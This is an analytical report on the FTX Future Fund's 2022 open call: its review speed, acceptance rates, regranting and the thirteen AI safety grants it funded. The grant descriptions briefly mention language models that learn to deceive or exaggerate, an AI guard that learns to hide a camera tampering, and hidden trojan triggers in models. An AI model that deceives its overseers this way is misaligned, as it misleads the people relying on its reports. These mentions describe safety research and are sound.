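### When the staff estimated cost-effectiveness

Another commenter, MichaelStJules, asked whether the fund made a rough cost-effectiveness estimate for each grant. Someone making such an estimate might multiply guesses for the size of a risk, the share of it that a project could remove and the project's chance of success, then compare the result with the cost. The answer can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the exercise forces people to state their assumptions.

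The fund made these estimates for only a minority of its decisions. Beckstead said that the staff tended to make them when they disagreed about a large grant, or about whether to fund a given area. For many applications he had some standard numbers in mind, including the size of each kind of existential risk and how easy it would be to reduce. His views were similar to those in *The Precipice*, where Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The fund had no standardised, carefully explained set of these numbers. The most important considerations were often how quickly a grantee's budget could reasonably grow, whether the grantee was working on a key problem, and how concrete and promising the plans were.

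MichaelStJules wanted the fund to publish its estimates. Otherwise, he argued, outsiders would have to guess the reasoning behind a grant before they could criticise it, so they would criticise less often and less accurately. Larks, a commenter who had made many structured estimates for a different grantmaker, had decided against showing them to applicants. Applicants' competence was one of the main inputs, and it was awkward to share that score with anyone who had done badly. The final scores also varied so widely that almost everyone would have looked poor next to the best. MichaelStJules suggested leaving out the competence score or publishing estimates only for successful applicants.

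By June, the fund was working on a standard process for estimating the cost-effectiveness of its grants, but it made most of its open call decisions without one. This saved a good deal of time and meant that the decisions rested largely on the judgement of the staff and their advisers.

### The weeks after the deadline

The fund's figures for the pace of its decisions come from different dates. In its June progress update, the Future Fund said that it had decided a large majority of applications within roughly two weeks and had needed more time for about 12%. Beckstead had written under the announcement on 21 April that about 30 of the roughly 1,700 applications were still unfinished. On 10 May Beckstead put the share of applicants with a decision at about 99%. If the two weeks ran from the closing date, the figures fit together like this:

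| Date | Days after the call closed | Applications still undecided |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 April | 14 | about 200 (12%) |
| 21 April | 31 | about 30 (2%) |
| 10 May | 50 | about 17 (1%) |

By this estimate, the fund decided about 170 of the slow applications between 4 and 21 April, so most people who waited longer than 14 days waited at most another two and a half weeks.

The Future Fund explained that the applications it was slow to decide were more complex, asked for larger sums, came from less familiar fields, or arrived close to the deadline. The fund had warned applicants on its website about complexity and size, and its condition that staff had to understand a request arguably covered unfamiliar fields. That passage of the website did not mention that applying near the deadline could mean a longer wait.

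Applicants' comments under the announcement broadly fit these dates. One who applied on 15 March learned of a rejection on 30 March. On 5 April, Brenner asked the fund to update everyone on its progress by email, on Twitter or on the forum, and guessed that a rush of late applications had overwhelmed the team. Another commenter seconded the request three days later. On 11 April, Thomas Landrain had been waiting three weeks to hear about three proposals. Ramakrishnan replied that Landrain should have received an email the day before. Ramakrishnan also found that the fund's message to another applicant, Kristin Van Wey, had bounced and that the fund had resent it.

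The fund told one commenter, who used the name Writer, that it would be in touch within two weeks, by 20 April. It must have sent that message around 6 April, which supports its statement that it updated nearly everyone still waiting within roughly two weeks of the deadline. Writer heard nothing by 20 April, emailed the fund in early May, got no answer, and raised the matter publicly on 10 May. Ramakrishnan responded within an hour, and Writer had an answer by email by the next morning.

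Two hours before Writer's complaint, Beckstead had assured another applicant that everyone without a decision had received an update on when to expect news. Writer had received one, but the date it gave had passed 20 days earlier. Khorton, another commenter, knew two people in the same situation, who both got answers a few weeks after they followed up with the fund.

Some of the anxiety had simpler causes. The form's automatic confirmation often went to spam, so several applicants did not know whether the fund had received their application. Ramakrishnan also pointed out that people who had used the separate forms to express interest or recommend a grant or prize would hear back only if the fund wanted to explore their idea. But one open-call applicant who had a confirmation still had no result on 7 June, 11 weeks after the deadline.

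These comments show that the fund lost track of some people, but they are weak evidence of how many. Applicants who got a prompt answer had little reason to post, and unhappy applicants who did not use the forum would have complained elsewhere or not at all.

Waiting also caused problems for applicants, even those the fund would eventually reject. Matt Boyd, who asked on 10 May when the last decisions would come, explained that the uncertainty made it hard to decide whether to accept offers of work that seemed less valuable. An applicant who expects an answer any day may turn down a short contract that they could have taken if they had known the answer would take two months.

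### Did the fund keep its promise?

IrenaK, the commenter whose criticism prompted Beckstead to quote the website, thought a complex review system was almost impossible to run in two weeks, especially with so many applicants. In IrenaK's view, the fund was right to take more time where it needed it, but the delay upset the plans of people who had relied on the advertised timeline. IrenaK concluded that the fund had poorly understood either its own capacity or the complexity of grantmaking, and that neither inspired much confidence.

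Beckstead accepted that some proposals had taken longer than 14 days and that "perhaps we should have communicated more carefully". But he said the text on the website "actually matches pretty closely" with what was happening. He said the fund had decided the vast majority of proposals on roughly the timeline it gave, and the exceptions were more complicated or expensive proposals, which it had said might take longer.

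Beckstead has the stronger argument about the number of decisions, since "most" means more than half and the figure was roughly 88%. IrenaK was right about capacity, though, and the fund later came close to admitting it. In June, the Future Fund said the call had been time-consuming and distracting, and gave the 14-day statement as one reason. The team had also expanded its regranting programme in early April, from a pilot of 20 people to more than 100 regrantors, just as decisions on late applications were due.

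Beckstead's defence is weakest on communication. The fund had aimed to keep applicants informed, and those with complex cases and no fixed date needed this most. By May the fund had few people left to write to, and a short email with a new date would have been enough for Writer.

The 88% figure is also a poor guide to how quickly the fund answered its strongest applicants. Only 69 applications succeeded, so all of them could have been among the 200 slow ones without changing the figure. This is unlikely, since the fund said it approved some obvious successes very quickly, but it did not say how many. For anyone with a strong proposal, the most attractive part of the promise was approval within a week for good requests under $1 million, but the fund did not publish the share it approved in that time. The $1 million limit would have excluded few of the 69 grants, since at least 55 were for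 less than $500,000.

The fund decided well over half of the applications within roughly two weeks, so the median wait can't have been much longer than that. It could have been three days or 13, depending on how soon the staff got through the many applications that had little to do with the fund's goals.

### Speed and the quality of decisions

No good evidence exists on whether the fund would have chosen better if it had taken longer. A hurried reading was most likely to hurt applicants who described a good project poorly, because a reader could mistake their applications for the many that were off-topic. A second reader gave these applicants some protection. The fund could have checked for such mistakes by asking new readers to spend longer on a random sample of its quick rejections, but it did not report doing this.

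Haste was probably a smaller problem for borderline applications. Beckstead said that a complex decision could take "as long as it needs to", and the staff spent a lot of time debating these cases. By June, they thought they had spent too much, and one change they considered for any future call was to spend less. That makes sense if the extra discussion rarely changed the outcome, but the fund published nothing that shows how often it did.

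One commenter under Beckstead's post compared the fund with Fast Grants, a programme that funded Covid-19 research very quickly. The commenter argued that Fast Grants could operate loosely because it was tiny beside the US National Institutes of Health, which provide more than $40 billion a year, so scientists it overlooked could still apply for public money. But the FTX Foundation was on its way to becoming the largest funder in effective altruism, so its mistakes would matter more. The commenter thought it needed to invest much more in its process and communication, but didn't want it to spend less or move more slowly.

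The comparison is only partly fair for AI safety. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund also made grants in that area, so an applicant whom the Future Fund rejected too hastily could apply to them. But Open Philanthropy's judgment might not have been very independent, given how closely it worked with the Future Fund.

Peter Elam, a rejected applicant, called the fundamentals of the programme "awesome" and praised its quick decisions and lack of red tape. He thought its greatest benefit might be to persuade other large funders to simplify their applications. He worried about the strain on the people reading the proposals and hoped it would not prevent another call. In June, the Future Fund said it had no plans for another in the next few months, and would reconsider when it had more capacity and could find a more efficient way to run one.

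## What the fund's own figures show

The Future Fund accepted 69 of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call, or 4%, and awarded about $27 million in total. These figures come from its June 2022 progress update. The fund also broke the grants down by subject and size there, and compared the results with what it had hoped for. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) posted the same text on the EA Forum as *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, and several readers there questioned its conclusions.

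In a forum thread called *Will FTX Fund publish results from their first round*, someone asked for a simple list of the funded projects, noting that Y Combinator publishes one for each of its rounds. Beckstead promised to review the process and share some lessons once the last complicated applications were finished. The staff later did so, and were fairly frank about what had disappointed them.

### Where the money went

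The update gives two totals for the open call, $26 million in its summary and $27 million in its detailed section. The larger figure fits better with the fund's other totals, which were $31 million in regrants, $73 million in staff-led grants and $132 million overall. If the fund rounded each of these to the nearest million, the open call must have distributed more than $26.5 million for them to add up.

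The FTX Future Fund divided the grants among its areas of interest as follows:

| Area of interest | Open call grants | Open call money | Grants by all routes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 16 | $12 million | 30 |
| Artificial intelligence | 15 | $5 million | 76 |
| Effective altruism | 10 | $3 million | 61 |
| Epistemic institutions | 9 | $3 million | 21 |
| Empowering exceptional people | 5 | $2 million | 18 |
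| Great power relations | 3 | $1 million | 6 |
| Values and reflective processes | 3 | under $1 million | 13 |
| Space governance | 2 | under $1 million | 7 |
| Economic growth | 1 | under $1 million | 9 |
| Research that can help the fund improve | 1 | under $1 million | 4 |
| Other | 4 | $1 million | 17 |
| Total | 69 | $27 million | 262 |

AI and biorisk received almost the same number of grants, but biorisk received more than twice as much money. The average biorisk grant was about $750,000 and the average AI grant about $330,000. One $1.5 million award to a mathematician at Cornell made up roughly 30% of the AI money, and the other 14 AI grants averaged around $250,000.

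The open call was also a minor source of the fund's AI grants, producing 15 of the 76, while regrantors produced 60 and the staff found one. The open call alone therefore considerably understates the fund's interest in AI. In biorisk, by contrast, more than half of the fund's grants came through the open call.

Part of the reason is the size of the grants. The open call accepted no requests below $100,000, whereas regrantors could support a student for a summer, and more than 20 of their grants were for between $3,000 and $20,000, mostly for students interested in AI safety. The two programmes handed out similar amounts of money in very different portions:

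| Size of grant | Open call grants | Open call money | Regrants | Regrant money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under $50,000 | 6 | under $1 million | 110 | $2 million |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 49 | $12 million | 47 | $7 million |
| $500,000 or more | 14 | $15 million | 11 | $23 million |

The 14 largest open call grants took more than half of the money. The six smallest totaled at most $300,000. Unless the fund waived its minimum request size, those six applicants received less than half of what they had asked for.

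Outsiders could not fully check these totals, because the fund's website listed only its public grants. One reader commented under the Future Fund's announcement that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship had been on the site on 31 August but had since disappeared. The reader also noticed that a grant to Michael Robkin appeared in the full list but not under the open call or the staff-led grants. The website probably just lacked a label, since the staff had named Robkin's work on protective equipment in their June update as one of the open call's discoveries. The count of 69 was also not final, because the fund was waiting for further details on two applications it was excited about.

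### From the first reading to the grant

The first reader of each application scored it out of ten for how plausible it was to fund. According to the FTX Future Fund, 43% of applications scored at least 4, and the fund accepted 9% of those. About 20% scored at least 6, which meant they deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund accepted 18% of those.

These percentages show roughly how the 69 grants were distributed by score. If there were exactly 1,700 applications, 340 scored at least 6, and about 61 of those (18%) received grants. Another 391 scored at least 4 but less than 6. The 731 applications in the two groups together received about 66 grants, which leaves about five for the middle group and three for applications that scored below 4.

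| First-reviewer score | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 | 18% |
| At least 4 but less than 6 | about 390 | about 5 | about 1% |
| Less than 4 | about 970 | about 3 | about 0.3% |

The conclusion that about nine in ten grants went to the top fifth of applications holds despite the rounding in the fund's figures. Its "20%" could be anything from 19.5% to 20.5%, and its "18%" could be 17.5% to 18.5%. With 1,700 applications, the top fifth must have received between 59 and 64 grants, or 86% to 93% of the total. With 1,750 applications, it could have received as many as 66.

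The lower rows of the table are much less certain, because small errors in large groups matter a lot when only a few grants are left over. The middle group could have received anywhere from none to ten grants, and the bottom group from none to seven. The figures therefore don't show whether the fund ever funded an application that its first reader had marked below 4.

A good first mark was close to a requirement for funding. Applications whose first mark put them in the top fifth were about 30 times as likely to succeed as the rest, though the fund still turned down roughly 280 of those 340.

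The first readers were estimating how plausible it was that the fund would pay for a project. The grants show only that the fund usually agreed with them, not that they were good judges of projects. Their marks may also have influenced the fund's decisions. Beckstead did not say whether an application's second reader could see the first one's mark. If a low mark usually led to a quick rejection, the procedure partly explains why few low-scoring applications received grants. The fund could have helped clarify this by publishing how often its two readers disagreed.

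The marks are also hard to reconcile with the staff's remark that a large majority of applications were not very focused on the fund's goals, since only 57% scored below 4. Either readers gave some loosely related proposals a 4 or 5, or "large majority" overstated the share.

### Which acceptance rate to use

During the argument in May about free spending in effective altruism, a commenter under Beckstead's post quoted MacAskill's statement that the fund had rejected over 95% of applications, and found it helpful. A second commenter was surprised that anyone found it helpful, and mentioned that a Walmart in Washington, DC, had reportedly rejected 97.4% of job applicants in 2014. Walmart's higher rate doesn't mean it was choosier than the Future Fund, because a rejection rate depends on who applies, and a funder can raise its own by advertising to unsuitable people.

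The objection is right, especially for this call, which the fund had made easy to enter and had promoted with what it called a "Twitter blitz". Doubling the number of hopeless applications would have lowered the acceptance rate without changing any decision about a serious one. The fund's figures give three acceptance rates: 4% of all applications, 9% of those with some plausibility and 18% of those that deserved a close look. The last is probably nearest to the experience of a competent applicant with a relevant project, though it depends on the fund's judgement of which applications deserved a close look.

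These figures don't include an acceptance rate for AI safety. The staff said that proposals squarely focused on the fund's priorities did much better than average, but they gave no number and didn't publish how many applications arrived in each area. Without the number of AI applications, we can't tell from the 15 AI grants whether the fund was generous or strict towards the field. The acceptance rate would be 15% if there were 100 applications, but 5% if there were 300.

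### The fund's hopes and what happened to them

The fund was most disappointed by the shortage of new founders. It had hoped to reach some in neighbouring circles but wrote that it "didn't really get much of that". Most of the applications that interested it came from people already working in its areas of interest or from the effective altruism community.

Locke_USA, the commenter who doubted that three weeks was long enough for outsiders, concluded that this result should hardly change anyone's mind about whether such founders exist. In reply, Minh Nguyen described hearing of the Future Fund only in mid-April, when the entrepreneur Alexis Ohanian happened to retweet it. Nguyen had connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, and was applying for another fellowship at the time. Someone whose foundation worked on space governance also learned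 of the fund after the deadline.

More than 1,700 people found the form, and a few latecomers don't prove that the publicity failed. Some of the outsiders it reached had causes with little connection to the fund's interests. Comments under the announcement ask for support for free books for children in California and insurance education in the Commonwealth. The fund could evidently attract outsiders, but it was harder to attract ones with a relevant plan within three weeks.

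The results within effective altruism were somewhat better than the staff expected. The staff would have been unimpressed if the applications had largely duplicated those that other funders in the movement, such as EA Funds, were already getting. But some were new, interesting and large, and the staff named Ray Amjad, Manifold Markets and the biologist Kevin Esvelt among those behind them.

Manifold is an unclear example because the fund counted its $1 million investment in the company as a regrant. Either the open call attracted the project and another programme funded it, or Manifold made a separate proposal. In the first case, the count of 69 grants understates what the call produced, and the fund's comparison of its programmes is harder to interpret.

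Some applicants responded to the request for massively scalable projects by asking for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The staff appreciated the ambition, but they had wanted projects that started no larger than necessary and could grow enormously once they showed signs of working, without becoming much less cost-effective. For a project to teach gifted teenagers, for instance, they would have preferred a request for $300,000 to run one summer course that others could copy in a hundred cities over a request for $50 million to build a school.

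The fund may have encouraged applicants to think of large budgets, since its form asked about eventual spending. As a project that did fit the description, the fund chose the Atlas Fellowship, which gives scholarships to promising high school students and had received a $5 million staff-led grant.

The fund had also hoped the open call would uncover projects it would not otherwise have considered. The call did this in biosecurity, where the staff named half a dozen examples, but it did worse in other areas. In AI alignment, they named only the award to the Cornell mathematician, though they may have had others in mind, since they called it "a notable grant" and not the only one. Regranting did better, as the staff thought most of those grants were opportunities they would not have known about by default.

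The FTX Future Fund judged that the open call had gone "somewhat worse than expected" but had given a reasonable return on money and staff time.

### Whose time counted

The open call took staff about twice as much time as they had hoped. They estimated that their other activities could produce more than twice as much value per unit of time, which was one of the main reasons they did not plan to repeat the call soon.

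The team also reported that regranting took less than half as much of its time per dollar as the open call. Since the two programmes distributed similar sums, regranting must have taken less than 60% as many staff hours in total. Regranting made 168 grants and the open call made 69, so regranting took less than a quarter of the staff time per grant, even including the work of designing and setting up the programme.

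The team saved this time largely because other people did the searching. In a comment on the forum version by Beckstead and colleagues, Dominik Peters asked whether the estimate of value per unit of time included the regrantors' hours. The staff did not answer in the thread. There were more than 100 regrantors, and the fund paid them according to the volume and quality of their grants. An average of ten hours each would have added more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person.

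Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison looked difficult anyway, because an open call presumably takes much more of applicants' time. If each of the 1,700 applications took five hours to write, applicants spent 8,500 hours, more than four years of full-time work, nearly all of it on proposals that were not funded. Counting those hours would make the open call look worse, whereas Peters's point would make regranting look worse. Cotton-Barratt thought an applicant's hour should not count the same as a grantmaker's.

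Which hours to count depends on the decision. The fund had a tiny team, so it made sense to focus on saving its own time when choosing what to do next month. Another funder deciding whether open calls are worthwhile in general should count everyone's time.

The estimate of value is weaker than the estimate of time. The staff presented it as their "sense" only about three months after the call closed, when few projects could have achieved much, so they were comparing the results they expected from two sets of grants. They also believed that the best staff-led grants would largely have been funded by someone else. For example, if a project had an 80% chance of getting the same grant from another funder, the Future Fund's grant added, on average, only a fifth of the project's value. The staff did not say whether their estimate accounted for this.

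The open call also gave people outside the regrantors' networks a way to apply, which a comparison based on hours leaves out. The fund did not publish a list of its regrantors, so these people had no obvious way to approach them. A commenter called Gavin defended keeping the list private, because known regrantors would attract flattery and tailored proposals. But he said the open call had compensated for this privacy, and asked how the fund would now find new or peripheral applicants. Another commenter, Linch, advised such applicants to try the Long-Term Future Fund, which had more capacity than many individual regrantors to assess beginners in AI safety.

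### Changes for a second call

The fund considered changes for a second call, including spending less time on borderline applications, using more outside reviewers and making the form more detailed. These would probably have saved time, but they would have done little to bring in new founders. The new form might even have discouraged them, because it would have asked how the work would improve humanity's chances of surviving or flourishing "thousands of years from now". An engineer with a good design for a protective mask may never have thought that far ahead.

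The fund did not propose a longer deadline. Soon after the launch, one commenter had suggested accepting ideas continuously and assessing them in rounds, which would have let people like Nguyen apply whenever they heard of the fund. It would also have produced more applications, and the staff already had too many to read.

The fund turned to other methods of finding founders. Its priorities for the rest of 2022 included prizes and experiments in recruiting people directly for projects it wanted to see. This followed the plan it had announced in February, but the fund was acting on the results of a test that had given outsiders very little time to respond.

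### Following up the people it rejected

The fund planned to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its own grants and investments, but it announced no plan to find out what happened to the applicants it rejected. This matters because a funded project's success does not show that the money caused it. A talented researcher might have done the same work with a grant from someone else.

Parker Whitfill, the commenter who proposed comparing projects above and below a funding line, asked how much the fund was doing to establish cause and effect. The staff did not reply in the thread. All of his suggestions required someone to reassess the applications a few years later, including the unfunded ones.

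The fund could not have used its first-reviewer scores alone for the comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. That method needs a score at which the chance of funding jumps. In the open call, most applications that scored 6 or more still did not get funding, and the fund reported no fixed cutoff. It would have needed a final score for each serious candidate and a firm rule for using that score to decide funding.

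Even then, the sample would have been small. Suppose there were 20 projects just above the funding line and 20 just below, and that ten of the funded projects and six of the others did well. That difference would be impressive if it were real, but chance could easily produce it. The comparison would also apply only to projects near the line, so it would not measure the value of funding the very best.

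Whitfill's other main suggestion was to approve some applications at random. The fund might take 60 borderline applications, remove any that could do harm, and fund a randomly chosen half of the rest. The funded and unfunded groups would then be alike on average in talent, contacts and everything else, including qualities the staff had not thought to score. Comparing so few projects would still give only a rough result, but a fund could add more projects to the comparison with each new call.

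A lottery would also have helped with the open call's main practical problem, since the staff had spent much of their time debating these cases. But if staff could reliably pick out the better projects by debating them, drawing lots would waste that knowledge. The fund had already partly randomised who could take part in its regranting programme, to make the selection fairer and avoid bad feeling.

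Either method would have needed a measure of success observable within a few years, and nobody can directly observe whether an alignment project has reduced the risk of a catastrophe decades away. Assessors would have had to rely instead on whether the project still existed, what it had produced and whether specialists found it useful. They would also have needed the cooperation of applicants the fund had rejected without explanation.

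## The AI safety applicants who were funded

In its June update, the Future Fund reported 15 open-call grants in artificial intelligence, worth about $5 million, but named only one recipient. By late July 2022, the public list of grants on its website, which was separate from its list of regrants, had 66 entries, each with a recipient, an amount and a short description. Thirteen of these grants, worth $5.2 million in total, were mainly for AI safety.

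These 13 grants very probably came through the open call. The public list covered both open-call and staff-led grants, but Beckstead and colleagues reported only one staff-led grant in AI, worth about $5 million, and none of the 13 exceeded $1.5 million. A few could still have been staff-led, because the staff could have made another AI grant between the June update and late July, and the fund may have counted one or two of the 13 under a different area of interest.

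| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1,500,000 | Alignment theory |
| Anca Dragan, University of California, Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that learn the values behind human choices |
| Sergey Levine, University of California, Berkeley | $600,000 | Risks of deception and persuasion by language models |
| Gabriel Recchia, University of Cambridge | $380,000 | Models that find flaws in other models' arguments |
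| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | $320,000 | Bringing academics into AI safety, and biorisk policy |
| Brian Christian, author | $300,000 | A book on human values and AI alignment |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Directors' salaries and the costs of a camp |
| Daniel Brown, University of Utah | $280,000 | Checking whether an AI system's values match a person's |
| Peter Hrosso, researcher | $230,000 | Language models that give probabilities for answers |
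| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Coaching, events and research training |
| Claudia Shi, Columbia University | $100,000 | Research assistants for a doctoral student |
| Siddharth Hiregowdara | $100,000 | Introductory materials on AI safety |
| Prometheus Science Bowl | $100,000 | A student competition on an alignment problem |

The median grant was $290,000. Three grants were for exactly $100,000, the smallest sum applicants could request. Perhaps these applicants needed less and rounded up, though $100,000 is also a natural figure to ask for.

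### Lionel Levine and alignment theory

The largest of the 13 grants, $1.5 million, went to Cornell University for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. It was nearly twice as large as the next largest grant.

Much alignment research consists of training existing AI models and observing what they do, for example by training a model to be helpful and then testing it in unfamiliar situations. Researchers in alignment theory try to define the problem precisely and prove when a solution would work. They might ask what must be true of any system, including one not yet built, for its good behaviour in training to continue elsewhere. A proof could apply to systems much more powerful than today's, but only if they satisfy its assumptions.

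The fund singled out this application because it was a project the staff "otherwise may not have considered funding", and the call had rarely produced such discoveries outside biosecurity. They described it as an application "to focus on AI alignment research", which suggests that they were pleased to see an established mathematician take up the subject. They published no assessment of his research plan, so their praise is better evidence of what they wanted from the call than of the quality of the theory.

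His application also matched an offer on the fund's website. A commenter under the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues quoted a passage about helping academics and others "step away from their current line of work or research" to protect the long-term future. Suggested methods included teaching buyouts, in which a funder pays a university to release a professor from teaching. Under the fund's cap on overheads, Cornell could have kept at most about $136,000 of the $1.5 million for indirect costs. The fund's description gave no duration, so the annual budget is unclear.

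Open Philanthropy later recommended $342,645 to Cornell for Levine's research on AI alignment and safety. This is some evidence that the Future Fund had chosen well, although the two funders thought alike and shared advisers. It does not show that Open Philanthropy would have paid for Levine to enter the field, because supporting a mathematician who already works on alignment is safer than paying one to begin.

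### The other university researchers

University researchers received six of the 13 grants and $3.7 million, or 70% of the money. Dragan and Brown were already studying how machines can learn what people want, so their grants extended existing work. Sergey Levine was the clearest case of an academic turning to alignment. He was best known for teaching robots through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results, and his grant was for a study of deception.

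Dragan's project concerned a common weakness of systems that learn values from human behaviour. They can mistake something that accompanies people's approval for its cause. For example, a household robot whose owner is pleased whenever the floor is clear might infer that the owner wants a clear floor, when the owner wants a pleasant home. Both explanations fit the robot's observations until a new situation arises, such as a child leaving a half-finished puzzle on the floor, which the robot might then put in the bin. Dragan planned to develop interactive algorithms to identify which features actually cause people's approval, so that what a system learned would hold in unfamiliar circumstances.

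Brown's project aimed to verify efficiently whether the values an AI system already has, whatever they are, match a person's. Observing the system in every possible situation is impractical, so an efficient test has to use a few situations in which a badly aligned system's behavior would reveal the mismatch, much as a driving examiner chooses a route with a difficult junction. Brown also planned studies with human users to test whether the algorithms worked in practice.

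Sergey Levine proposed to study language models combined with offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a record of past actions and their results instead of by trial and error. A company could use this method to train a sales chatbot on thousands of old conversations, with a reward for each sale. If the most successful salespeople exaggerated, the chatbot could learn to exaggerate too, even if no one intended it.

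Recchia wanted to train versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to point out flaws in the arguments that other models gave for their answers, then test whether these criticisms helped non-experts judge the arguments correctly. People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A critic could make that easier, but a persuasive critic could also convince people that a correct answer was wrong, so the test with human judges was essential.

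Shi, a doctoral student at a famous university, received a much smaller grant. It paid for research assistants to support Shi's work on AI safety, at an average of about $33,000 a year for three years.

### Organisations and individuals

Two of the seven grants outside universities went to existing organisations. AI Safety Camp, which ran research programmes for newcomers, received funding for part of its two directors' salaries and the logistical costs of an in-person camp. AI Safety Support received general funding for individual coaching, events and research training.

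ALTER was a new organisation whose first aim was to build links with universities, through conferences and grants, and find researchers who could work on AI safety. It also worked on policy to reduce biological risks, so not all of its $320,000 was for AI. Prometheus Science Bowl was a competition for high school and college students, and its grant supported work on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of how to make an AI system report what it knows when people can't check the answer. For example, a system that guards a building might know that a thief has replaced the camera feed with a recording. If its trainers reward answers that look right to them, it may learn to report that nothing is wrong.

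The other three recipients were individuals. Hrosso planned to train language models to give a range of answers with probabilities, as a prediction market does, instead of a single confident reply. Hiregowdara planned to produce high-quality materials for people learning about AI safety. Christian was already well known for *The Alignment Problem*, a popular book on the subject, and the fund helped pay for him to finish another book.

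| Type of applicant | Grants | Money |
|---|---:|---:|
| University researchers | 6 | $3.66 million |
| Existing organisations | 2 | $0.49 million |
| New organisations and one-off projects | 2 | $0.42 million |
| Individuals outside universities | 3 | $0.63 million |

Seven of the 13 grants, worth $3.9 million, paid for technical research. The other six, worth $1.3 million, paid for training, outreach and writing. None was mainly for AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should control AI.

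The absence of governance grants is surprising, because the fund was open to policy work in other areas. It gave $820,000 to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance to work with the United Nations on preventing existential risks. Perhaps few people proposed good governance projects, or the fund counted them under other areas of interest. One of the two AI grants missing from the table could also have been for governance. Regrantors did support some AI governance work, giving $35,000 for a policy retreat on governing AI and $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for research on AI policy and high-skill immigration.

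### Three routes for AI safety money

The fund spent more on AI through regranting than through the open call, and the regrants were usually smaller. Beckstead and colleagues gave these totals in June:

| Route | AI grants | AI money | Average AI grant | AI share of the route's money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open call | 15 | $5 million | $330,000 | 19% |
| Regranting | 60 | $11 million | $180,000 | 35% |
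| Staff-led | 1 | $5 million | $5 million | 7% |

Ought received $5 million for Elicit, its AI research assistant, which was nearly half of what regrantors spent on AI. The fund hoped this work would help people supervise AI systems by checking how they reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Regrantors spent about $6 million on other AI work, only slightly more than the open call spent on AI, but they spread it over 59 grants averaging roughly $100,000.

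The staff estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to projects they would have been happy to fund even without deferring to the regrantor. The programmes therefore differed less in which projects the funders liked than in who found the projects and how small a funding request could be.

The two routes also supported some of the same kinds of people. Olle Häggström, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, received a $380,000 regrant for research and teaching on existential risk and AI, the same amount that Recchia received from the open call. ALTER received both an open-call grant and a $200,000 regrant, which paid for a mathematician to work with the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy for 18 months to three years.

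Competitions were much more common among the regrants. Regrantors backed at least five in AI, worth $525,000 in all. In one, contestants looked for tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Finding such tasks would be useful because companies usually expect a larger model to be better. In another, contestants tried to detect trojans, hidden triggers that make a model suddenly change its behaviour. Regrantors also gave AI Impacts, a research group, up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI researchers that the fund had praised in its project ideas list.

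### Students and career changers

Only 9% of the open call's grants were under $50,000, compared with 65% of the regrants, and none of the call's 13 AI grants was that small. Regranting was therefore the main source of support for people who needed a few months' pay to study AI safety or try out the work.

Regrants to individuals often covered a fixed period. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of research on AI safety. Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of salary and computing time. Aaron Scher received $28,500 for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley. Aidan O'Gara, an undergraduate, received $46,000 for a salary, computing and a scholarship while working on language model safety. Kris Shrishak received $28,000 to study how cryptography might help with AI safety.

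None of them could have requested these sums through the open call. Apart Research, a new organisation that planned to share research ideas and bring people into the field, could not have requested its regrant there either, because it was for $95,000.

The largest programme for beginners was ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and technical AI safety. A regrant of up to $490,000 could support up to 100 students, an average of $4,900 each. The fund counted this in its statistics as a single grant of between $50,000 and $500,000, so the number of small grants understates how many students regranting helped.

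The organisers of such a course could have applied to the open call, as AI Safety Camp did. The $100,000 minimum excluded small requests, but an organisation could still request a larger sum and distribute it in small payments to many people. An unaffiliated student still needed an organisation willing to run a programme, or a regrantor willing to recommend a personal grant.

Getting a grant from a regrantor depended on luck as well as contacts. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while some of the most active had spent their entire budgets and been given more. Two equally promising students who each knew one regrantor could therefore have very different chances of being funded.

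### Did reputation count for too much?

The commenter MatthiasSa liked the format of the call, but had warned before the deadline that hurried reviewers might rely on reputation. He expected this bias to mainly benefit well-known effective altruist organisations and established people at elite American and British institutions. He argued that this would waste money because an extra grant achieves less at an institution that already has plenty. He also thought that it could discourage good applicants from trying again, and that the fund would miss chances to reach communities with new ideas, talent and donors of their own.

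The 13 grants give his worry some support, mainly because $3.4 million, or 65% of the total, went to five recipients. Lionel Levine, Dragan and Sergey Levine were established professors at leading American universities, and AI Safety Camp and AI Safety Support were already known in the field. The other eight recipients were a more mixed group that included a doctoral student, a new organisation and a student competition.

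Professors usually ask for more money because they have research groups to pay. A project with several doctoral students costs more than a set of introductory materials, even if a funder thinks equally well of both. The number of grants is therefore a fairer measure than the amounts, and by that measure the well-known applicants don't dominate.

The call's design could have made the decisions depend more on the proposal or more on the applicant. It's hard to judge a plan for alignment theory from the 100 words that the form allowed, so a reader would give more weight to the applicant's mathematical record. The specialists who read most of the successful applications could judge a proposal's substance better than a hurried generalist, but they would also have been more likely to recognise the applicants' names.

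Lionel Levine's award fits the worry in that it gave a large sum to a professor at a rich university. But it also brought a mathematics department into a field that had few of them, which is close to what MatthiasSa wanted. A rule against funding famous institutions would have prevented the award.

Testing whether the fund favored eminent applicants would require the rejected AI applications. If the fund received 20 proposals from eminent applicants and 200 from others, and funded five from the first group and ten from the second, the success rates would be 25% and 5%. Even that gap could arise because the eminent applicants wrote better proposals. The fund could have removed names and institutions from a sample of applications and asked new readers to score them, but it did not report doing this.

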